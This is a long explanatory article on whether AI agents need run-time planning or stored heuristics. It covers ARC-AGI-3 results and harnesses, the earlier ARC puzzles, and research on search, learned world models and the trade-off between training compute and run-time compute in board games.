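OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, a method it calls compaction. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth. These are OpenAI's measurements of its own model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 earned its score on the unpublished games, which seem to be harder. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

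The Foundation's figures for Astra show how memory interacts with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

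With the Standard harness, raising Astra's thinking effort from medium to maximum adds 24 points. It also nearly halves the cost, because Astra needs fewer actions and so fewer calls to the model. With the Provider Adapter, extra thinking makes almost no difference. One explanation is that Astra spends much of its thinking under the Standard harness reconstructing what it had already understood. OpenAI noticed something similar with Sol, which thought less before each action once it could remember. But the Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100% that extra thinking has little room to improve them, so it could still matter in harder games.

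The gain comes from letting the model keep an abstraction after building it, without new weights or a new search algorithm. This weakens the case for treating the Standard score as a measure of how well a model learns, and Chollet has partly conceded the point. He told OpenAI that testers may not use harnesses made for the benchmark, but may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and the cost.

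Like REGENT, which looks up similar moments in demonstrations, DeepMind's AdA adapts through memory, without changing its weights or comparing plans. The Adaptive Agent Team trained it by reinforcement learning on a very large range of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). Some of the rules were hidden, such as what happens when two objects touch. AdA got several attempts at each new task and remembered the earlier ones. It typically explored on early attempts and used what it had found on later ones, adapting about as quickly as people do. A stored policy with a good memory produced this behaviour, which resembles experimentation followed by planning. The test tasks were new to AdA but set in the same kind of world as its training, so it had far more relevant practice than the designers of ARC-AGI-3 intend to allow.

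### Exploring, hand-coding and writing the game as a program

StochasticGoose, the winner of a preview competition in 2025, trained a small neural network while playing to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those more often. It didn't try to work out what the games were about. This method is much better than acting at random, because in a game where the only clickable object covers 16 of the 4,096 cells, 255 of every 256 random clicks do nothing. But it is still brute-force exploration, which gets a very low score under the current rules. An agent that needs 20 times as many actions as the human would score 0.25%, or nothing if the five-fold limit stopped it first.

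A hand-built harness can be very efficient in the game it was written for. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with such a harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score shows that the model could perceive the grid and operate the controls well enough, so problems with perception or control don't explain its near-zero score on the full benchmark. The harness's builders had supplied the abstraction, and it didn't transfer. Two games are a small sample, but the result fits the record of specialised game programs.

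Other developers leave the game unspecified and, like the makers of Twin, have the agent write its own program of the rules. In Schema, the harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe, the language model works roughly as follows:

1. It decides which parts of the picture are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. It writes a program that predicts how each action changes them.
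3. It tests the program against every move recorded so far, and revises it wherever the prediction is wrong.
4. It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that should win.
5. It plays the sequence in the real game, and returns to the modelling if something unexpected happens.

The benchmark's scoring does not penalise searching inside the program. If there are five possible actions at each step and the shortest solution takes eight steps, there are 390,625 sequences of that length. A computer can check them all, skipping positions it has already seen, and the agent then takes only eight actions in the game.

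The program can match every recorded move and still be wrong. Suppose every block the agent has pushed moved one cell and stopped against a wall. That record fits both a program in which blocks move one cell per push and one in which they slide until they hit something. The agent needs to push a block in an open space to find out which is right, but it may not try this. Simplifying the program can also help, since a rule with special cases for levels 1 and 2 will probably fail on level 3.

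Zeng and colleagues report 98.98% on the public games using Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% using GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.33% on the same games with the official harness. But whenever a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. This would raise the average even without a stronger model. If a game is equally likely to score 60 or 90, one run averages 75, while this rule averages 82.5. The reruns can account for at most a small part of such a large improvement, but they make the exact figures hard to compare with anyone else's.

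Several other teams have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which can have a second agent build and test an executable model, at 100% on the public games. ARC Prize gave its first $37,500 milestone prize for ARC-AGI-3 to The Duck, a small open model that plays by writing and running Python code.

These results don't establish that the agent needs a complete model of the game. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% with a harness that stores the whole history of play in a log and lets the model look up the parts it needs. In the research behind this harness, it used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than Schema and a similar system, with similar scores. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place in the paper track of the 2026 competition with an approach that also gives the model its full history and lets it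 search that history with code. The Strands agent wrote 734 scripts over 25 games, or about 29 per game, and some of them may well have been small world models. So this is evidence that a strong language model doesn't need to be told when to write an executable model, rather than evidence against such models.

*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes et al., 2025) comes closer to isolating the contribution of search. The researchers gave a language model a written description of a game's rules and some recorded play, and had it write a program that lists the legal moves, computes their effects and detects when the game is over. Monte Carlo tree search then used this program to choose moves. In nine of the ten games, four of which were new, this agent did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. The comparison is with a 2025 model, and the agent didn't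 have to discover the rules or the aim. But it suggests that a language model can sometimes describe a game well enough for search to play it better than the model would.

An agent can also write its model in ordinary language. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes an agent that starts with only a list of actions and, after each complete game, revises a written account of the rules and a strategy for winning. It learned Minesweeper, Sokoban and a simple game about crossing a frozen lake, though these are familiar games that a language model has probably read about. Language can express vague or partial rules, which are often all an agent has early on. However, nobody can run a written description against the recorded moves and get a definite mismatch.

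### What Astra and Opus 5 wrote down

The Foundation's testers observed that Astra builds compact symbolic models without a harness that instructs it to. It expressed the mechanics of a game as logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking the position and planning moves. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median human tester. Opus 5 had earlier translated games into algebra and was the first model the testers had seen work out equations for reflections.

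An equation of this kind can replace many separate observations. If a game reflects objects across column c, an object in column x appears in column 2c − x. With the mirror at column 30, an object in column 12 appears in column 48. An agent that has seen two or three examples can guess the formula, check it on the next move and then use it for all the other columns. If the mirror moves to column 25 on the next level, the agent only has to change the value of c.

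This is close to what supporters of run-time search predicted, since the agent makes an abstraction for the current task and then uses it to plan. But the models' written output shows only that they represented the rules explicitly, not how they found them. Astra may have compared several hypotheses before choosing one, or it may have produced the right rule at once because it had seen thousands of similar rules in training.

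### Earlier puzzles: search and training for each task

Static puzzles leave out exploration, which makes it easier to see how different methods infer a rule. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two people without any training solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

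The best entry in 2020 solved about 20% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 by searching through programs built from hand-written operations, such as rotating a grid or filling a shape. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, as it does for plans.

The next big advance, in 2024, was test-time training, which reached 53.5%. Before answering, the system briefly trains its network on the puzzle's own examples, usually with rotated and recoloured copies. This method falls between run-time search and stored heuristics. Gradient descent searches for a new heuristic by adjusting the network's weights after the task arrives, and the network then answers without comparing alternatives.

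Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, arrived soon afterwards. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet describes ordinary language models as stores of programs and a prompt as a way to retrieve one. He suggested that o3 instead searched through possible chains of reasoning for one that fitted the puzzle. This was a guess, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed how o3 worked. But *ARC-AGI-3* notes that even in March 2026 the newest language models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they couldn't adapt at run time, whereas Opus 5, a reasoning model, scored 97.5%. This is good evidence that run-time computation matters for these puzzles, although reasoning models also get extra training in how to reason, so what they have stored explains some of their success.

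Very small networks can do surprisingly well on ARC puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*, which won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025, describes small networks that refine an answer repeatedly. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, matched such networks on the public puzzles with a small transformer that starts from random weights. It trains for an hour and a half on the training puzzles and the test puzzles, with the test answers hidden. It learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle, so it can treat puzzles separately while sharing what they have in common. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports about 76% for a network with 75 million weights, after roughly four hours of training and testing on one graphics card.

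Both networks do far worse on ARC-AGI-2, scoring about 7% and 17%. Vakde points out that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so a network can solve many of the test puzzles by learning those concepts. Puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 apply several rules in sequence, and the right combination may be new even if each rule is familiar. Cognizant's developers originally meant their network to guide an evolutionary search for the right grid. The search worked less well than they hoped, and the network was more useful for proposing answers itself.

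Search without a neural network also remains competitive for its price. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. ARC Prize reports that the 2025 competition winner, a language model with test-time training, scored 24% on the private puzzles at $0.20 each. Combining the two systems gave 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The sets of puzzles weren't all the same, but the gain suggests the two methods tend to solve different puzzles. In December 2026, Chen's winning system reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, and a network of 76 million weights trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

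### Practice on similar games

The Foundation believes that developers have trained their models, deliberately or not, on puzzles much like those in its older benchmarks. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC-AGI uses for these numbers, but the prompt hadn't mentioned the benchmark or its colours.

A developer can prepare a model for secret puzzles without seeing them. The model can invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. If the practice puzzles cover the range of possible rules densely enough, the model hardly has to adapt to a new one. This is another case of amortisation, and it can gradually turn a test of run-time learning into a test of stored heuristics, even if the questions stay the same.

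The same may now be happening with ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Foundation's analysts attribute its much higher score to stronger logical reasoning, but Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Witness, shows a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the open-weight model Kimi K3. In a game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his results can't show what training data Anthropic used. An agent with many stored heuristics would also be expected to fail this way.

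The near-perfect scores for executable models are even weaker evidence, because they come from the 25 public games. Developers can adjust a harness after watching it play these games, and newer language models may have been trained on them. ARC Prize verifies such scores only in extraordinary cases. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, claims only to have saturated the public set, because the model in his experiment was newer than the games and he hadn't tested it on unseen ones.

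Astra's results on unpublished games and those of the competition entries are stronger. They show that current systems can learn a new game in about as few moves as a person, at least when developers have had months to study that type of game. This is still expensive, even though people finish most of these games in a few minutes. ARC-AGI-3 launched with 110 games outside the public set, so Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost at least $237 per game, and its cheapest run with the Provider Adapter cost at least $157.

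## Whether planning helps on tasks outside the training set

ARC-AGI-3 scores don't separate the effect of planning from that of training, memory and anything else that helps a model in an unfamiliar game. A cleaner test keeps a trained network fixed and changes only whether, or how much, the agent plans with it. In such tests, planning sometimes multiplies the number of problems an agent solves and sometimes reduces it. Most of these tests use unseen, larger or rearranged versions of a familiar problem, so they are weak evidence about problems with entirely new rules.

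### Earlier work on learned models

Hamrick and colleagues reported in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) that planning was most useful during learning and was not enough on its own for strong generalisation. An agent that plans in a new situation still depends on a model and a value function learned in earlier ones.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021), Anand and colleagues tested MuZero, the Atari system that searches with a learned model. It generalised well to new levels of Procgen games, but the results were less clear on new tasks in Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. This difference makes sense, because a new level follows rules the model has already learned, while a model trained on opening drawers may predict badly what happens when the arm turns a tap.

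### One heuristic, used with and without search

*Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner, 2026) avoids the problem of a faulty model by using classical planning problems, in which the agent receives an exact description of the objects, the possible actions and their effects. The paper's network estimates, for each action available in a situation, how many steps a plan starting with that action would need.

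In each round of training, a weighted A* search looked for solutions to the training problems, and the network learned from what the search found, which improved the next search. Weighted A* works like the A* search described earlier for mazes, but it doubles the estimated number of remaining steps, so it commits more readily to paths that look promising.

The trained network was tested in two ways. The greedy version takes whichever action has the best estimate and never revisits that choice. The other version runs weighted A* with the same estimates, with a limit of 10,000 candidates or one hour per problem. The test problems came from the 2023 International Planning Competition and were much larger than the training problems. In Blocksworld, for example, where the agent rearranges stacks of blocks, the training problems had at most 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488.

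The table gives the percentage of 90 test problems solved in each domain. It also includes LAMA, an untrained planner that computes its heuristics from the description of each problem.

| Domain | Greedy | With search | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 100 | 79 | 61 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 41 | 29 | 40 |
| Ferry (carrying cars) | 87 | 77 | 78 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 20 | 28 | 13 |
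| Miconic (running a lift) | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Rovers (collecting samples) | 24 | 11 | 79 |
| Satellite (taking images) | 61 | 33 | 100 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 14 | 32 | 44 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 100 | 27 | 33 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 73 | 57 | 77 |

Adding search reduced the number of problems solved in eight of the ten domains. Averaged over all ten, the greedy version solved 62% of problems and the searching version 47%. But LAMA, which relies entirely on search, also averaged about 62%, and did much better than the greedy version on Rovers and Satellite. The results therefore show that this particular search often made poor use of a good heuristic, not that stored heuristics are better in general.

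On puzzles, the same method gave the opposite result. The researchers trained it on Sokoban layouts and tested it on 1,000 held-out layouts of the same size. The greedy version solved 681, and the searching version solved all 1,000 after examining an average of only 207 candidates. On held-out puzzles modelled on the video game The Witness, search raised the number solved from 667 to 1,000.

PushWorld, a relative of Sokoban with awkwardly shaped blocks, was a harder test of generalisation. The network was trained on computer-generated puzzles and tested on 63 human-designed ones. The greedy version solved 5 of them and the searching version solved 48. LAMA solved 60, but on the puzzles that both it and the searching version solved, LAMA examined roughly 30 times as many candidates.

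Even the greedy network learned from data that search produced. The kind of search also mattered. When Aichmüller and colleagues instead trained the same architecture with AlphaZero's Monte Carlo tree search, the policy solved 31% of the Blocksworld problems and none in six other domains. They acknowledge that AlphaZero might do better with more computation and tuning. On a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, their own method never found a solution during training, so the network had nothing to learn from and failed every test, with or without search.

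### How search can do worse than the heuristic guiding it

Aichmüller and colleagues give two reasons why search did badly on the larger problems. One is that there are too many possible actions. The hardest Childsnack problem has 46.7 million at the start, so trying each once would take over 4,000 times the search's limit.

The other is that the network remained good at comparing actions within one situation after its estimates had become unreliable across situations. A greedy agent only needs to compare actions within one situation. A* also has to decide whether to continue along its current path or return to an earlier alternative, which requires estimates on a consistent scale.

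For example, suppose a problem takes 100 steps. A good first move leaves 99 steps and a bad one leaves 101, but the network estimates 60 and 62. Both estimates are far too low, yet the greedy agent still picks the good move. After ten good moves there are 90 steps left, and the network estimates 58. Weighted A* adds the steps taken to twice the estimate, which gives 10 + 116 = 126 for the current path. The bad first move scores 1 + 124 = 125, so the search returns to that move. With accurate estimates, the scores would have been 190 and 203, and the search would have continued along the good path. If there are thousands of bad first moves, the search can use up its whole budget near the start.

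With unlimited time, A* would recover from these mistakes, because it examines the possibilities systematically. It can also find shorter plans even when it doesn't solve more problems. On Miconic, where both versions solved nearly every problem, search cut the average plan from 490 steps to 268.

### Routes with ten times as many stops

Camerota Verdù, Castelli and Bortolussi, in *Scaling Combinatorial Optimization Neural Improvement Heuristics with Online Search and Adaptation*, tested search on a problem where evaluation is always exact, finding the shortest round trip through a set of points. They took a network that other researchers had trained on trips with 100 stops. It starts from a random route and improves it by repeatedly choosing a section to reverse. They left its weights unchanged and added a beam search, which keeps several routes at once:

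1. From each route it has kept, the program samples one or more changes that the network recommends.
2. The network continues from each result until it has made about 20 changes.
3. The program measures all the new routes, keeps the shortest ones and repeats the process.

A plain beam search does the same but measures the routes after every single change. The table shows how much longer the routes were, on average, than those of Concorde, a specialised solver:

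| Stops | Network alone | Beam search, 20 changes at a time | Plain beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| 200 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 31.5% | 20.7% | 14.5% |

The network alone had the same running time as the 20-change search, so the improvement didn't come just from running longer. The plain search took somewhat longer on the larger problems. The benefit of the 20-change search, in percentage points, grew as the problems differed more from the training data, but the routes still got much worse.

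The best search method also depended on the size of the problem. A route may have to get longer before it can get shorter, and a search that checks every change will discard such routes too early. At 1,000 stops, however, the network's choices are so unreliable that letting it make 20 changes without a check gives worse results than checking too often. A third method judged each change by looking about 20 changes ahead, but kept only the first of them. At 1,000 stops it took ten times as long as the network alone and produced routes 103% longer than Concorde's.

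Changing the network's weights helped more than searching with the old ones. Camerota Verdù and colleagues fine-tuned part of the network on a small set of problems with 1,000 stops, a tenth as many as in the test, using experience generated by the beam search. The excess fell from 20.7% to 11.5%. When they fine-tuned the network with its original training method instead, the excess rose to 82%. This fits the earlier finding that planning is especially valuable during learning.

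The paper also lists results for GLOP, a learned solver that splits a large route into smaller parts. Its routes with 1,000 stops were only 3.1% longer than Concorde's, and it took a small fraction of Concorde's time. On this problem, dividing the task well helped far more than adding search to a weak heuristic.

### When the model is wrong too

The searches in these experiments knew exactly what each action would do. An agent with a learned model also has to cope with prediction errors, which feed into later predictions. If the model adds an error of ε at each step, and each later step multiplies existing errors by L, then after H steps the error can reach

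ε · (L^H − 1) / (L − 1).

Suppose a model misjudges an object's position by 1 millimetre per step, and each step multiplies the existing error by at most L. If L is 1.2, the error can reach about 16 millimetres after 8 steps and 87 after 16. If L is 0.5, as it might be for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, the error never exceeds 2 millimetres. The useful planning depth therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

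*MA-WAM* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss of accuracy in tasks where several agents cooperate, including simulated robots and small StarCraft battles. A frozen policy proposes eight possible sequences of actions, and a learned world model predicts the reward from each. The agents carry out the first step of the best sequence, observe the result and plan again. The correlation between predicted and actual rewards was 0.81 for predictions 8 steps ahead but 0.65 for 16 steps, so the researchers limited the planner to 8 steps.

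This planner scored an average of 22.0% higher than the policy acting directly, and did better in 26 of 30 settings. That comparison alone can't show whether the world model helped, because the planner also generated more candidates. Zou and colleagues therefore added a control that generated the same eight sequences but chose one at random. Choosing with the world model scored an average of 25.6% higher than choosing at random, and did better in 23 settings.

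Choosing randomly among eight proposals should work about as well as taking a single proposal, so the difference between 22.0% and 25.6% is probably mostly noise. One unusually large gain also raises the average. The experiment is still good evidence that choosing with a learned model can help. But Zou and colleagues trained a separate policy and world model on each setting's data, so we can't tell from this result whether planning helps on a held-out task.

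The more plans a search considers, the greater the risk that it picks one only because the model overrates it. Suppose one plan is worth 20 points and the model rates it correctly. All the others are worth nothing, but their ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each bad plan has a 2.3% chance of being rated above 20. With 8 bad plans, the chance that at least one is rated above the good plan is 17%. With 100, it is 90%. MA-WAM's planner has some protection against this because it only considers a few plans proposed by its policy, which probably resemble the behaviour in its training data.

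*When More Planning Hurts Learned Planners for World Models* (Chen, 2026) describes a small experiment that may show this effect. The agent has to push a T-shaped block into position and finish with the pusher in the right place too. It updates each plan repeatedly to lower the cost that a learned world model predicts. Chen replayed the same first ten commands in every run, then let the agent make 4, 8 or 12 updates to its next plan. All later plans received 8 updates.

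Over 16 cases, the agent succeeded 9 times with 4 updates to the plan, 8 times with 8, and 7 times with 12. In one case, the agent succeeded with the plan it had after 4 updates, which had a model-predicted cost of 19.7. After 8 or 12 updates, the model's predicted cost was down to 10.3, but the agent failed.

This is very weak evidence about how often extra planning hurts. The 16 cases came from eight scenes with two world models each, and all the changes were in one scene. Chen also couldn't tell whether the cause was the model's predictions, the way it measured distance from the goal, or something the agent did later. The result does show that a falling predicted cost doesn't guarantee progress.

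### Learning when to plan

If planning helps mainly where a stored policy is weak, an agent could save time by planning only there. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained an agent to choose between planning and using its reactive policy in five simulated navigation and manipulation environments. The policy had learned to imitate a planner on half of the tasks, and the other half were new to it. The planner used A* with a perfect model.

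Every action took one unit of time, and planning took half a unit for each step of the plan, so a ten-step plan took 15 units to make and carry out. The agent decided whether to plan based partly on how much four copies of the reactive policy disagreed, since disagreement is a sign of an unfamiliar situation. The table gives the average time per attempt, including planning, so lower is better. The planner could look a short, medium or long way ahead, and the third column uses the best of these for each environment.

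| Environment | Always react | Always plan, best depth | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | 133.0 | 44.7 | 24.3 |
| DoorKey | 135.2 | 27.2 | 25.1 |
| Fetch | 132.4 | 30.0 | 12.2 |
| Maze | 56.2 | 24.5 | 19.3 |
| Navigation | 140.8 | 41.2 | 39.6 |

Planning at the best depth was much better than always reacting, and choosing when to plan was better still. But planning at the wrong depth could be worse than not planning. In Box Push, a simplified Sokoban, an agent that always made short plans scored 306.1, compared with 133.0 for one that always reacted (lower is better). Short plans rarely extend far enough to solve the puzzle, and a badly pushed box may be impossible to recover.

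When Labiosa and Hanna added a little random noise to the agent's actions, it reacted in about 70% of its decisions, up from about 45%, and rarely made long plans. The agent carried out each plan to the end without checking whether it was still on course, so deviations accumulated even though its model was perfect. An agent that replanned after every step, as MA-WAM does, would probably be less affected by noise but spend more computation on planning.

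In another experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions. The agent gradually planned less and eventually stopped planning in all three environments tested, so planning was useful only until the policy had learned the answers. This can happen only if similar tasks keep coming up. The agent also appears to have been evaluated on the same 20 tasks it used to learn when to plan, so the experiment is better evidence about how it handles inputs unfamiliar to the policy than about whether it can judge when to plan in a new environment.

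### Which problems need search

A simple policy solves Blocksworld without search. The agent puts every block on the table, then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. No block moves more than twice, so even 488 blocks need at most 976 moves. An unnecessary move does little harm because the agent can always undo it. This helps explain how a network trained on fewer than 30 blocks can handle 488.

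Sokoban is different because a push can be irreversible. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the agent may have lost the puzzle long before it runs out of moves to try. A general rule for choosing pushes would have to recognise every such trap in advance.

Dominik Drexler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, turn this difference into a mathematical result. Their policies consist of explicit rules, which can select an object in two ways. With a "load" rule, every object that fits the description must lead to a solution, so the agent can take any of them. With a "choose" rule, only one needs to work, and the agent backtracks if its choice fails. The agent therefore searches only where the policy contains a choose rule.

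The researchers argue that their search-free policies probably cannot solve every solvable problem in an NP-hard family. Such a policy can evaluate its rules in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of objects. The researchers also require a property that prevents the policy from running forever, and prove that it limits the number of steps to a polynomial. If such a policy solved every solvable problem in a family, running it would be a fast way to find out which problems have solutions. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard families, because it would imply that P = NP.

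Adding choose rules lets a policy cover more problems, but hard problems still take a lot of computation. If a solution involves k real choices with up to B options each, the agent may have to try about B^k combinations, so it needs good heuristics to keep k small.

To test the approach, Drexler and colleagues had a language model write a policy for each of 43 benchmark sets, while other programs checked the policies and looked for problems on which they failed. The language model needed choose rules in only 11 of the sets. The table compares the policies with three general planners on held-out problems:

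| Kind of policy | Test problems | Learned policies | LAMA | BFWS | Levitron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search (32 sets) | 1,500 | 1,486 | 1,034 | 867 | 1,117 |
| Some search (11 sets) | 390 | 223 | 234 | 247 | 281 |

Policies that needed no search solved almost every problem in their domains and easily beat the planners, but all three planners did better than the policies that had to search. The held-out problems came from the same domains as the training problems. Many of these domains are old and well known, so the language model's training text may have included good strategies for them. The results are therefore better evidence that compact policies exist than that a learner could discover them in an unfamiliar domain.

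Hardness results concern the worst cases, so a stored heuristic can still solve many individual problems. The greedy network of Aichmüller and colleagues solved 68% of the small Sokoban layouts without search, even though Sokoban is PSPACE-complete and therefore believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. It solved only 14% of the competition's Sokoban problems, which had up to 79 boxes on a 99-by-99 grid.

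A problem can have a long solution without needing search. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes at least 1,048,575 moves, and the policies in the theorem can't solve it because they can produce only plans of polynomial length. But a simple rule gives each move: alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

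The need for search also depends on how good the solution has to be. The simple Blocksworld policy finds a plan but often moves blocks unnecessarily. Drexler and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no search-free general policy can always find the shortest plan.

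## How training compute trades against run-time compute

If a stored heuristic and a search can do a task equally well, the choice between them comes down to cost. Developers pay for training once, however often people use the system afterwards, whereas search adds to the cost of every decision. If a system costs T to train and c per query, its lifetime cost over n queries is

T + n·c.

Suppose system B costs more to train than system A but less per query. B becomes cheaper overall once n exceeds

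(T_B − T_A) / (c_A − c_B),

which is the extra training cost divided by the saving per query. The maze table described earlier, which broke even after roughly 100 trips, is a simple case.

The formula assumes that both systems perform equally well, and it doesn't account for delay. A robot that has to react within a tenth of a second can't use a search that takes a minute, however little compute the search uses.

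### Ten times the training in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and run-time compute in Hex. Jones trained AlphaZero agents with a search of 64 positions per move, then varied the size of the search when they played. On a 9-by-9 board, agents given ten times as much training compute could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the run-time compute. This trade-off ends when the search is down to a single position, since it can't be reduced further.

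Run-time compute is competitive with training compute, even though an agent uses far less of it. Jones suggests this is because a search has to find a good answer only for the current position, while training has to improve the network's answers across every position it might meet.

Jones's training runs reached only about 10^17 operations, so the following figures are illustrative. Suppose 10^18 operations of training produce an agent that needs 1.5 × 10^10 operations per move. At Jones's rate, 10^19 operations of training would produce an equally strong agent that needs only 10^9 per move. The second agent takes 9 × 10^18 more operations to train but saves 1.4 × 10^10 per move, so its total compute is lower after about 640 million moves. A player makes at most 41 moves in a game on this board, so this would take more than 15 million games.

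The next tenfold increase in training compute uses ten times as much extra compute as the last and saves a fifteenth as much per move, so it takes 150 times as many moves, or about 96 billion, for the savings to match the extra training. Further increases also soon leave little search to remove. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a figure of about 4.12 million operations per position searched for one of Jones's networks. At that rate, 10^9 operations cover a search of about 240 positions, and two more tenfold increases in training compute would reduce it to about one.

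It can be cheaper to stop partway. At 640 million moves, both agents in the example have a lifetime cost of about 1.06 × 10^19 operations. If Jones's rate also holds between them, an agent with about 3 × 10^18 operations of training would cost only 5.6 × 10^18 in total. In general, a fifteenfold saving for each tenfold increase means that c falls in proportion to T^−1.18. The lifetime cost is then lowest when

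T = 1.18·n·c,

so the cheapest plan puts about 54% of all the compute into training and the rest into playing. To follow it, a developer needs a rough idea of how often people will use the agent.

Training compute has a similar effect in other board games. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Jones found that an agent's rating in Hex rises with the logarithm of its training compute, at the same rate on every board size, and Neumann and Gros found much the same in Connect Four and Pentago. These results make Hex look less like a special case, but they don't confirm the fifteen-for-ten exchange rate in other games.

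### AlphaGo Zero without its search

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) entered two versions of AlphaGo Zero in an internal tournament. One searched for five seconds per move, while the other did no search and played the move to which the network gave the highest probability.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
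| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

The network alone was nearly as strong as the search-based program that had beaten the European champion. But it was 2,130 Elo points weaker than the same network with search. A player with a 200-point advantage wins about 75% of the time. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

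This is a huge benefit from search, but nobody established how much more training the network would have needed to make up the gap without it, or whether any amount would have been enough. The network had also learned from search. An earlier, smaller version trained on 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for every move, or about 1.6 trillion simulations in total if the games averaged 200 moves.

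### Chess without looking ahead

A chess network can learn from another program's search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position to estimate the player's chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion labelled pairs of positions and moves, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 8,864 days. A transformer with 270 million parameters then learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move.

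To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. This is a very shallow search on a broad definition, but the program never considers the opponent's replies. Ruoss and colleagues also trained small networks that output a move directly. These solved 65.7% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83.3% for small networks that rate each move. Most of the difference seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position provides about 30 ratings but only one best move.

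The large network reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each requiring a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the network can't have succeeded by memorising them.

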